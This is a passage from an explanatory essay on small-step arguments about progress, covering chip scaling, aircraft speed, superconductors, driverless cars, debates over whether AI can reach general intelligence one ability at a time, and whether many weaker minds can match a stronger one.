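where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers halve every dimension of a transistor. C halves, and they can also halve V and double f. The power per transistor falls to ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of what it was. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip runs twice as fast without getting any hotter.

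This worked only while the voltage could keep falling. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when switched off, so around 2005 chip makers had to stop lowering the voltage. Each earlier halving had brought it closer to that limit. With the voltage fixed, another halving would leave the power per transistor unchanged and make each square millimetre produce four times as much heat.

Engineers could have predicted this, because Dennard's paper already noted that leakage wouldn't shrink with everything else. They were less sure when it would start to matter, and Intel had hoped its Pentium 4 design would reach about 10 gigahertz. Computing as a whole kept advancing, because chip makers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel.

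### Propellers, jets and Concorde

In April 1939 a German Messerschmitt set a speed record of 755 kilometres per hour. No other piston-engined plane beat it until 1969, and then by only 21 kilometres per hour.

Propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, which is about 340 metres per second near the ground. A tip moves forwards with the plane as well as round in a circle, and its total speed is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are the speeds of these motions. The faster the plane flies, the more slowly the tips must move round to stay below the speed of sound. At 755 kilometres per hour, or 210 metres per second, the tips reach the speed of sound when they move round at √(340² − 210²) ≈ 267 metres per second.

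Jet engines don't have this problem, and in November 1945 a British Gloster Meteor flew at 975 kilometres per hour. Propeller planes might have become a little faster after that if people had still needed them to set speed records.

The switch from propellers to jets hardly shows in the overall record of airspeeds. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed between 1903 and 1976 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and it came in 1956, when jets were already common. So the claim that engineers can make planes a little faster stayed true, while the same claim about propeller planes stopped being true. A smooth trend across a whole field is therefore poor evidence that the current method will keep working, and a limit on that method is poor evidence that the field will stop advancing.

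Engineers knew about the problem with propeller tips by the 1920s. They had no working jet plane to copy, but artillery shells already flew faster than sound, so no law of physics ruled out faster flight. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, and the first jet plane flew in 1939.

Passenger planes later stopped getting faster for a different reason. Concorde carried passengers at about 2,180 kilometres per hour from 1976 to 2003, but airliners now cruise at around 900, about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Faster flight was physically possible, since an American spy plane passed 3,500 kilometres per hour in 1976. But Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as other airliners, and in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Objections to the noise were predictable, since thousands of people had complained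 when the government tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, but the rise in oil prices in 1973 was harder to foresee.

In Chalmers's terms, a defeater prevented Concorde from having successors. The steps were possible, but nobody took them. The same thing happened with tall buildings. The Egyptians built a pyramid 146.5 metres high, and according to Grace, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

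### A limit that turned out to be wrong

A predicted physical limit is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. From 1911, researchers slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures. Physicists thought a theory from 1957 ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked near that limit, and a year later they found another that worked above 90 kelvin. AI Impacts counts the second discovery as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

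In 1985, both the trend and the accepted theory would have supported a sceptic about high-temperature superconductors. The theory explained the known superconductors well, but the new ceramics were a different kind of material. The limit on propellers was more reliable because it followed from measurements of air and the geometry of a spinning blade.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have tested a small-step argument while people were still debating it. Many carmakers expected to improve driver assistance, such as automatic braking, until the car could drive itself. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, rejected this idea in his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, comparing it to hoping that hard practice at jumping would one day lead to flying. The project, which later became Waymo, referred readers to the talk in *Scenes from the street, June 2015*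 for its reasons for building a fully self-driving car.

Urmson's most convincing evidence came from a 2013 trial. The project lent cars to 100 Google employees who weren't working on it, gave them two hours of training and told them to pay attention to the road. One man turned round to get a laptop and cable out of his bag and plugged in his phone while the car was doing 65 miles per hour. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves. If so, the car and driver together can become less safe even though each version of the software is better than the last, and the step premise fails.

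Urmson also compared how often driver-assistance and self-driving systems have to act. American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, so an assistance system rarely has to step in. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile, which is 100 million over the same distance. He said the difference was like that between a runner's speed and the speed of light.

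This comparison exaggerates the difficulty. If every wrong decision caused a crash, the car would need an error rate below one in 100 million to match human drivers. But it decides again a tenth of a second later and can correct most of its mistakes. Many of its decisions also nearly repeat earlier ones, such as the decision to stay in the lane.

Urmson's last argument was that driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars have to handle uncertainty differently. If a pedestrian might be about to step into the road, an assistance system can't brake, because drivers wouldn't accept a car that kept stopping for no reason. A self-driving car can slow down and collect more sensor data. Because the two systems have different jobs, improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. When the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether Tesla's driver-assistance route was a dead end, Urmson agreed, though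 he expected such systems to save many lives.

By late 2026 Waymo was well ahead. In September its service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by August.

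Tesla has got further than Urmson's comparison suggests. It developed its robotaxi software from the assistance system in its customers' cars, and began offering rides in June 2025 with a human monitor on board. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities in Texas and Florida where the cars now carry passengers without a monitor. On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, though this may include supervised miles (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The unsupervised total was 380,000 miles in late July and had passed one million by 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026).

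The cars that Tesla sells still need a driver's supervision. In the United States the company still calls their system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but it dropped the name in Europe after German objections (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its robotaxi fleet, which operates within mapped zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

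So assistance software could grow into something that drives without supervision, at least in some places. Tesla replaced the inattentive driver Urmson worried about, first with a monitor whose job was to watch and then with limits on where the cars could go. Waymo also advanced in small steps, from motorways to city streets and from one city to the next. Its first 10 million miles took ten years, and the next 10 million took about one. The two companies differed mainly in the safety standard they kept fixed. Waymo aimed from the start for a car that was safe without a driver, while each version of Tesla's assistance system only had to be safe with an attentive one.

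In 2015 people already knew that a system with two eyes and a brain could drive, and no known physical limit ruled out a machine that could do the same. They didn't know how long it would take to build one. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. The project later became Waymo, which opened its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area about a year after that target.

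## Whether machines can reach general intelligence one ability at a time

Machines have learned to drive and to do many of the thousands of other things people do with their minds. The simplest argument for AGI is that this will continue until they can do all of them. People also argue from human intelligence, the only general intelligence we know. Evolution produced it through small inherited changes, and in principle an engineer could replace a human brain one neuron at a time.

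### From some tasks to all tasks

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that there were now machines that think, learn and create. He expected their abilities to grow until the range of problems they could handle was "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", in a passage quoted by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. As a small-step argument, this becomes:

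1. Machines can do some of the tasks that people do with their minds.
2. Whenever machines can do some of these tasks but not all of them, people can get them to do one more.
3. Therefore people can get machines to do all of them.

If the list of tasks is finite, the conclusion follows. But past successes support line 2 less than they seem to, because researchers usually try the easier tasks first. Success on those is weak evidence that machines can do the harder tasks that remain.

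The conclusion could also be true without giving us AGI, because a thousand machines that each do one task don't amount to a single machine that can do them all. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has left in anger, and later uses the episode in a novel. A machine containing a chess program and a novel-writing program couldn't do this unless some part of it could recognise how the game was relevant to the novel. People can also handle tasks that nobody has thought to list.

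### The first step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used "first step fallacy" to mean treating an early success as evidence that the last step will succeed too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, traced the fallacy's history in 2012. He pointed out that someone who climbs a hill has no reason to expect to reach the sky by continuing to climb.

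Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that there was no reason to think AI researchers were making progress at all. This doesn't follow from the first point. A walker in thick fog may not know whether a path leads to the village, but if it does, every step along it brings her closer. To show that the early researchers made no progress, Dreyfus needed evidence about where their path led, which the lack of a guarantee didn't provide.

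The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the objection in 2021, when she listed four fallacies in thinking about AI, including the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. In her view, researchers kept running into the problem of common sense, and a program could become very good at chess or quiz questions without acquiring common sense.

### Papert's reply

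Dreyfus noticed in the 1960s that AI projects tended to succeed early and then run into unexpected difficulties. He concluded that intelligent activity is divided into separate areas, and that digital computers were already close to the limits of the areas they could handle. He described researchers who disagreed as "hypnotized by the assumption that intelligence is a continuum".

Papert (1968) replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that the failure of one program doesn't show that every program would fail. Dreyfus had written, for example, that a computer would take too long to find an item in a very long list. He was imagining a program that reads the list from the beginning, but people don't look up telephone numbers that way. If a million names are in alphabetical order, a program can find one in at most 20 steps by looking at the middle name, discarding the half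 that can't contain the name it wants, and repeating.

Papert also thought the early experiments were far too small to support general conclusions. The first chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Even if a task was beyond the computers of the 1950s, a computer with a million times the capacity might manage it. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While one of his papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play against a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

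Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier to building an intelligent robot:

- Turing barriers, which are things that no finite machine can do
- theory barriers, which are gaps in what researchers currently know
- economic barriers, such as the cost of a large enough computer
- people barriers, meaning a shortage of talented people to do the work.

Only a Turing barrier would make a step permanently impossible, but a stalled project can look much the same whichever barrier stopped it. Papert expected an intelligent system to need a great deal of knowledge and therefore to be large, so he thought money and people mattered most.

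Papert's reply is convincing against those who infer a permanent limit from early failures. It doesn't show that machines can always master one more task, and he didn't say it did. He thought success in limited areas gave researchers some indication of how to proceed.

### What later successes show

Digital computers have since done much of what the critics doubted. Dreyfus questioned whether a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and in 2024 a robot built by Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people of varying ability. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program could understand a story in which a boy finds his toy box "in the pen", because this requires knowledge that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Language models now routinely interpret the phrase correctly.

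If today's language models lead to AGI, Simon's 1957 conclusion will have been true, but the abilities of his programs will still have been poor evidence for it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wrote programs that followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrast this school, which relied on logic, with a rival school that relied on statistics and took its inspiration from the brain. Language models belong to the rival school, since they learn from examples.

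Balloonists rose to about 3 kilometres in 1783 and 7 kilometres in 1804. Someone might have concluded that people would reach the Moon by going a little higher each time. People did reach the Moon in 1969, but they went by rocket. A balloon can't leave the atmosphere because it rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces.

Dreyfus was also only half right. By 1992, when he published *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he regarded the argument over rule-following programs as finished and presented the book as "a view of a bygone period of history". He had good reason to doubt those programs. But he had also predicted that significant progress in some areas, including translation, would require an entirely different kind of computer, and the neural networks that now translate run on digital computers.

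The case for line 2 is much better now than it was in 1957. Simon's generation had to write a new program for almost every task, whereas a single model today can translate, write software and answer medical questions. Developers have added abilities to one model after another by broadly similar methods, which gives some reason to think the next steps will resemble the last ones. The breadth of current models also weakens Mitchell's objection, which was strongest against programs that could do only one thing.

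The evidence is uneven, though, because the models METR tested in November 2026 were weaker at work that has no checkable answer. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when a computer can mark the answers, but this is much harder when experts disagree about what a good answer is. Success on tasks with checkable answers is strong evidence about other tasks of that kind, but weaker evidence about tasks where experts disagree.

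### Evolution as proof of a path

Dreyfus never denied that a physical system could be intelligent. In a passage that Papert quotes, he accepted that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behaviour. Evolution also shows that a series of small changes can lead to such a device:

1. Our earliest ancestors had no intelligence.
2. Each generation differed only slightly from the one before.
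3. People have general intelligence.
4. Therefore a chain of small changes leads from no intelligence to general intelligence.

We already know that this chain of organisms reached general intelligence, so the argument isn't a forecast. It refutes the claim that general intelligence needs a leap too large for small changes to produce. Every organism in the chain also survived well enough to leave offspring, so the route didn't require a long series of unworkable designs.

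Getting from here to AGI requires a further premise about engineers. Chalmers argues in his essay on the singularity that because evolution had no foresight, people, who can plan, should in principle be able to produce the same result much faster.

Engineers have large advantages over evolution. They can reuse a part from one design in another, reject a bad idea before building it, and use materials that no animal could grow. But they also take different steps, and an endpoint that is reachable by one set of steps may be unreachable by another. Evolution alters the genes of organisms that already work, whereas AI developers alter programs, so they may meet an obstacle that evolution did not.

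Biology has a similar case. Evolution got from simple chemicals to bacteria, so a path exists. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a chemically synthesised genome, but the researchers had copied nearly all of the genome's sequence from a natural bacterium and had put the genome into an existing cell. They didn't have to work out how to design a living thing from scratch, so the result provided little evidence about how close anyone was to doing that.

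Developers couldn't simply replay evolution on a computer either. Suppose that the animals alive at any one time have 10²⁵ neurons between them, and that simulating a neuron takes 1,000 calculations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, would then take around 3 × 10⁴⁴ calculations. A computer that did a billion billion calculations a second would need about ten billion billion years. The premise about engineers is therefore plausible only if they can find large shortcuts. They have already done so for flight, by building planes without repeating the evolution of flying animals.

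### Only the successes ask

Intelligence may also have been harder to evolve than its appearance on Earth suggests. Suppose that simple life exists on a billion planets. If human-level intelligence evolves on half of them, 500 million planets will have inhabitants who can ask how hard it was. If it evolves on one in 100 million, ten planets will. In both cases, everyone who asks will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so finding that it evolved on ours doesn't by itself tell us which case we are in.

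Some philosophers disagree. They think you are more likely to exist if there are many observers, so your existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Biology can't settle this dispute, because it is about how to reason from one's own existence.

We also can't judge how hard intelligence is to produce from how long evolution took. Suppose intelligence depends on one lucky event that would take 100 billion years on average, on a planet that stays habitable for only 5 billion. The event would happen on only about 5% of such planets. On those, it would be almost equally likely to happen at any point in the 5 billion years, so the inhabitants would find that it took about 2.5 billion years on average. If the event were a hundred times rarer, far fewer planets would have inhabitants, but the average they found would be almost the same. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out this effect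 in 1983.

Better evidence comes from animals whose intelligence wasn't necessary for humans to exist. Octopuses can solve puzzles, and their last common ancestor with us was probably a small worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. Crows also evolved impressive problem-solving abilities separately from apes. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck. These cases don't show whether the stages before the common ancestor, or the last stage from apes to humans, required such luck.

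The selection effect matters only for claims about how easily a blind search or an engineer would find a path, and it gives no reason to doubt that a path exists.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Evolution built general intelligence out of living cells, so a sceptic can still say that it needs living cells. The neuron-replacement argument addresses this objection. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Suppose surgeons replace one of them with an electronic device that responds to any incoming signals exactly as the neuron would have. Let P(n) be the statement "with n neurons replaced, the person behaves exactly as they would have with none replaced".

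Let P(n) be the claim that a person behaves the same after surgeons replace n of their neurons with electronic ones. P(0) is trivially true. If P(n) is true and the surgeons replace another neuron, its neighbours receive the same signals as before, so they respond in the same way, as do their neighbours, all the way to the muscles. P(n + 1) is therefore true, and by induction the person still behaves the same when all 86 billion neurons are electronic. They can still hold a conversation and learn Portuguese.

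The step premise is unusually strong because each replacement preserves the behaviour exactly, so there are no small losses to add up. The argument would work without the small steps, which only make the result easier to picture. If every device matches its neuron, the surgeons could replace all the neurons at once and get the same result.

The argument makes several assumptions. The device has to copy everything about the neuron that affects behaviour, including its electrical signals, its response to hormones and other chemicals, and the way it forms new connections. Other cells in the brain may need replacing too. The conclusion is about electronic devices in general, so extending it to digital computers also requires assuming that a computer can calculate what a neuron does. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Most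 researchers reject this, but the replacement argument doesn't rule it out.

No real device would match a neuron perfectly, but it may not have to, because neurons are noisy and the brain copes with their ordinary variation. Consistent errors would be more dangerous than random ones. If every device sent signals 1% too often, nobody would notice the first replacement, but billions of them together might cause a seizure. A successful test of one device, or even a thousand, wouldn't rule this out.

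The neuron-replacement argument is good evidence that a machine could behave as intelligently as a person, but almost no evidence about when anyone will build one. Even with perfect devices, surgeons who replaced one neuron a second would need about 2,700 years to replace a whole brain. The argument also gives no evidence about adding abilities one at a time, because the person whose neurons are replaced has all of them from the start.

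### Whether the person would still be conscious

P(n) concerns only behaviour. The person with the electronic brain says "I'm still conscious" by construction, whether or not it is true, so we can't find out by asking them.

Chalmers argued in 1995 that a person whose neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial ones would stay conscious. Otherwise, consciousness would either disappear suddenly when surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or fade gradually. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that one tiny replacement could end all experience. If experience faded instead, there would be a stage at which someone at a basketball game sincerely believed and said that the players' shirts were bright red, but had only a faint experience of pink. This person would be thinking clearly and yet be completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers considers this so implausible that he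 concludes experience probably wouldn't fade.

The philosopher John Searle instead imagined that the patient goes blind during the process and wants to say so, but hears their own voice report a red object in front of them. Chalmers replies that the brain still works the same way, so nothing in it could explain the patient's new and desperate thoughts.

Chalmers argues that the laws of nature probably don't let consciousness fade unnoticed or disappear when a single neuron is replaced. Neither possibility is contradictory, and he doesn't claim otherwise. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue can therefore accept one of them and still agree with every step of the argument about behaviour.

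### Possible in principle, out of reach in practice

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that some program could think like a person. But they argue that finding such a program by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time or data. If they are right, AI could keep improving without ever coming close to human thought.

Their argument features a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. She has perfect data, consisting of pairs of situations and human responses, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her program A only has to do slightly better than chance. For a situation s, let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that a person might show. The requirement is

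Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to beat that by ε(n). This margin can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time she trains a program, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible in the same sense.

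Van Rooij and colleagues then turn to a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of 0s and 1s with a single 0 or 1. They know that either a short, fast program predicts the second part perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time once the strings get long. (Like most results of this kind, it rests on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.)

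If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. She would run it on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and see whether the best one beat a coin toss. Since no fast solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia has no fast learning method. The work such problems require can grow quickly. If it doubled with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, a 100-bit situation would take a computer that does a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

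They apply the result to building a mind in parts. If engineers could quickly model each ability and quickly join the models together, they could quickly model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. So at least one of those tasks must be intractable. The reasoning is valid, and if the theorem applied to AI developers, it would show that a step premise about adding abilities is false without identifying the step at which it fails.

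### Replies to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method could work very well on human behaviour and still fail on those examples.

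Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out easy tasks. If we replace "human behaviour" with "whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly bright", every step of the mathematics stays the same. The conclusion is then that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones in a reasonable time, which is plainly false.

Van Rooij and colleagues meant their idealised conditions to make Ingenia's task easier than real AI development, so that its difficulty would be a minimum for real development. Perfect data does make the task easier, but Guerzhoy points out that requiring her method to learn any pattern, instead of only human ones, makes it harder, so the proof doesn't establish a minimum. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which classifies sceptical arguments by the kind of limitation they appeal to, uses the case to show how stating an argument formally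 can reveal its flaws.

Finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable wouldn't be enough to repair the proof. People can encrypt a message with a secret random key, for example, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. Neither could another person, so this is hardly a limit on human-level AI. A successful repair would need an exact description of human behaviour and a reason why it is hard to learn. It would probably also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. Image-recognition networks have a structure that suits natural images, and nobody has proved that no bias could suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that this proof doesn't rule out AGI, not that AGI is achievable.

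Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, which isn't the same as matching their abilities. A chess program that beats the world champion often plays moves that no person would consider, so it would do badly on a test of whether it plays like a human.

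## Whether many weaker minds can match one stronger mind

Developers who can't yet build a more intelligent AI can still run many copies of the one they have. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a small-step argument that enough copies could match any stronger mind. Suppose that enough agents with an IQ of 100, given enough time, can do anything one agent with an IQ of 101 can do. Suppose also that enough agents with an IQ of 101 can do anything one with an IQ of 102 can do, and so on up the scale. Then it seems that enough agents with an IQ of 100 can do anything an agent with an IQ of 1000 can do.

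Carlsmith raised this as a consideration against hard barriers, not a proof that none exist. A hard barrier is a task that a stronger mind can do but no number of slightly weaker minds can. Anyone who believes in such a barrier seems to have to put it between two almost equal levels of intelligence, and Carlsmith asked, "can epsilon [a very small amount] really make that much of a difference?" But Carlsmith also noticed that the same reasoning seems to imply that enough mice could invent general relativity, which seems wrong.

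The IQ numbers are only labels for levels. IQ tests compare people with one another, and an IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, which no test could measure.

### One agent or a group

Each step of the ladder compares a group with one agent. A group of 100s matches one 101, and a group of 101s matches one 102. To get from the 100s to the 102, we need enough 100s to match the whole group of 101s, but the premise only covers matching a single agent.

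A reader of Carlsmith's essay used a weightlifting example to show that this gap matters. Enough four-year-olds can lift anything one five-year-old can, enough five-year-olds can lift anything one six-year-old can, and so on up to the national champions and the world record holder. But no crowd of four-year-olds can lift the record weight, because there isn't room for them all to hold it.

Suppose that only four people fit around a bar, and that a person at level k can lift 10 + 2k kilograms. Four people at level k can lift 40 + 8k kilograms, which is always more than the 12 + 2k that one person at level k + 1 can lift. But four people at level 0 can lift only 40 kilograms, which is less than the 42 that one person at level 16 can lift.

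The weightlifting example also answers the question about epsilon. Carlsmith's argument assumes that the ladder can fail only if some agent can do something that no number of slightly weaker agents can. The example has no such agent at any level, but the ladder still fails.

Another reader suggested changing the premise to say that for any group of agents at level k + 1, some number of agents at level k can together do whatever that group can do. These steps can be chained, because each one starts and ends with a group. But the new premise is a much stronger claim, and it fails at the first step in the weightlifting example, where four people at level 1 can lift 48 kilograms and no number of people at level 0 can lift more than 40.

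The repaired premise would be true if a group could replace one stronger agent both when that agent works alone and when it works in a team. Four weak lifters can't replace one strong lifter in a team because they take up four places at the bar. A committee that replaces one engineer on a project may have a similar problem, since the other engineers have to explain everything to the whole committee.

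Even if every replacement works, the final group may be far too large. There are 900 steps from 100 to 1000. If replacing each agent takes two from the level below, replacing one agent at the top takes 2⁹⁰⁰ at the bottom, a number with 271 digits. If each level needs only 10% more agents than the one above, the bottom level needs about 2 × 10³⁷. At 1% more, it needs about 7,700, which a large company could employ. So a claim that "enough" agents could do something is not very informative without an estimate of how many each step needs. Carlsmith also warned that even if slightly weaker minds can substitute for a stronger one in principle, there may not be enough of them, or enough time.

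### What has to fit in one head

The reader who proposed the weightlifting example thought that a limit like the crowded bar also applies to thinking, because a person can notice a connection between two parts of a problem only while holding both in mind.

Suppose a problem involves 1,000 facts and each person can keep ten in mind. There are 499,500 pairs of facts, and one person covers 45 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 11,100 people, which is a lot but possible. If the solution depends on seeing 11 facts at once, no number of these people will find it that way, but one person who can hold 11 might, so a very small difference in ability matters in this case.

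People get round this limit by combining several facts into one idea. A chess master sees one familiar arrangement where a beginner sees eight separate pieces. But somebody has to find the right way to combine the facts, and the combined idea can leave out a detail that matters.

Christiano described a harder case, in which a supply of workers who have never encountered calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each works for only one day. The natural approach needs at least one worker who understands the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it to any of them in a day. If so, the understanding would have to be spread across many workers, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

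Workers can leave notes, but the next worker has only a day to read them. If learning the subject takes 300 days, notes help only if they make the subject 300 times faster to learn, or divide it into parts that a worker can handle without knowing the rest. A worker could easily check that a line of algebra follows from the line above without knowing what either means, but judging whether a chapter introduces curved space too early seems much harder for such a worker.

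A limit on time or memory can have the same effect as a limit on intelligence, even if every worker in the example is as intelligent as Einstein.

Forgetting can also turn a gradual difference into a hard limit. Suppose a student learns 20 facts a day and forgets 1% of what she knows each day. Her knowledge levels off at 2,000 facts, because she then forgets 20 a day. She will never master a subject that requires her to know 2,500 facts at once. A student who learns 26 a day can eventually master it, because her knowledge levels off at 2,600. The researcher Carl Shulman said in a 2023 interview that some people can't learn certain fields because they forget the skills faster than they acquire them. But he thought that scientific ability mostly declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff below Einstein's level. Other people would have discovered general relativity later, when there was more evidence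 for it.

### When groups do better and when they do worse

Research on human groups supports both sides. In *Groups more or less than the sum of their members*, Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs (2016) describe two contradictory traditions. One goes back at least to Gustave Le Bon's account of crowds in the 1890s and holds that groups are generally worse than individuals acting alone. The other, which includes Adam Smith, holds that groups achieve far more than the same people could separately. Baumeister and colleagues say that giving members different roles makes groups more effective.

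Smith's best-known example was a pin factory where ten workers made 48,000 pins a day by dividing the job into steps. He thought none of them could have made even 20 a day working alone. The worker who sharpened the points didn't need to know how to make the heads. The textbook on general relativity is difficult because nobody knows how to divide it up like that.

Coordination also takes time. In a group of n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that each pair has to spend 1% of one person's working day keeping in touch. The work that gets done, measured in people, is then

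n − 0.01 × n(n − 1)/2.

A group of 100 does the work of about 50 people, and no larger group does better. A group of 200 does the work of one person. Real organisations avoid this loss by having most people talk only to their own team and its manager. That works well if the manager understands the whole problem well enough to divide it cleanly, which again requires one mind to hold a good deal at once.

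### Errors that outrun the repairs

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Carlsmith that there might be a threshold of reliability below which a mind makes errors faster than it can find and remove them. This resembles von Neumann's threshold for machines with unreliable parts.

A simple model shows why a small difference in reliability could be decisive. Suppose that correcting a mistake introduces r new mistakes on average. If r is less than 1, getting rid of one original mistake takes

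1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

repairs. This is 10 repairs if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. If r is 1.01, the mistakes multiply, and a large project will almost certainly never be free of them. Someone who watched a worker make a single repair couldn't tell 0.99 from 1.01, but a group of workers at 0.99 can finish the project and a group at 1.01 can't, however many workers it has.

Cotton-Barratt's suggestion also implies that minds just above the threshold would be extremely inefficient, since they would spend nearly all their time on corrections. In the model, a worker at 0.99 needs ten times as many repairs as one at 0.9. A manager might therefore be able to tell that the threshold was near, because the number of repairs would rise steeply before the work became impossible.

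Groups can lower r by having several people check each repair, if the checkers don't all miss the same things and someone listens to them. The blog post *How Group Minds Differ* argues that individuals are better than groups at systematically considering how they might be wrong. Organisations can at least hold discussions, but staff hesitate to pass bad news up to the few people at the top whose opinions matter most.

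### Mice, people and pencils

Mice may be unable to invent general relativity because they are below a threshold that people are above. The ladder would then break somewhere between mice and people but could still hold from an IQ of 100 upwards. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* supports this view, arguing that human thought is universally capable. Some systems may be too complex to fit in a human brain, but people may be able to model them with pen and paper, so the remaining limits are only quantitative.

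In one sense, many weaker minds clearly can match a stronger one, because anyone who can follow simple instructions can run any computer program by hand, given enough paper and time. Suppose a very intelligent AI does a trillion calculations for each word it writes. One person doing a calculation a second would need almost 32,000 years per word. A million people would need about 12 days if they could divide the work perfectly.

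But the people would only be acting as parts of a computer, and they might not understand the words. They would also need someone to give them the program. Carlsmith excluded such cases for mice, along with the case in which the mice run about at random until they happen to produce the theory. If we exclude them for people too, the pen and paper help only with problems that somebody in the group can understand at least in part. A limit can also be decisive even if it is only quantitative, like the number of places round the bar.

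### What is different about AI copies

Readers who were more optimistic about the ladder replied that AIs would need much less time to coordinate than people do. Copies of one model share the same training, so they don't have to learn each other's vocabulary or methods, and they can read each other's notes in seconds. In the model above, if each pair needs a tenth as much time to keep in touch, the best group size rises from 100 to 1,000 and the group does the work of about 500 people, though there is still a limit.

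AIs can also avoid part of the textbook problem. If one worker did learn relativity, every new worker would still have to start again, because brains can't be copied. Developers can copy an AI after it has learned something, though this helps only if at least one AI can learn the subject. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be little better than one at catching an error.

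Carlsmith's other reply was that checking may be easier than producing. Even if a large team at 999 can't do what an agent at 1000 does, it might still be able to evaluate the agent's work well enough. For example, a child can check a completed sudoku that took an expert an hour. It is less clear that the day-long workers could tell a good relativity textbook from a subtly wrong one. Christiano suspected that for arguments, the difference in difficulty is superficial, because a group that can reliably evaluate arguments can also build good ones by proposing pieces and keeping those that pass.

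### Teams of models in practice

Where a computer can check the answers, many attempts by a weaker model can beat one attempt by a stronger model. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it fixed 56% at least once, and tests that came with the bugs showed which attempts had worked. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43%. On maths problems without an automatic checker, the right answer was often somewhere among the attempts, but choosing the most common answer stopped giving better results after a few hundred attempts.

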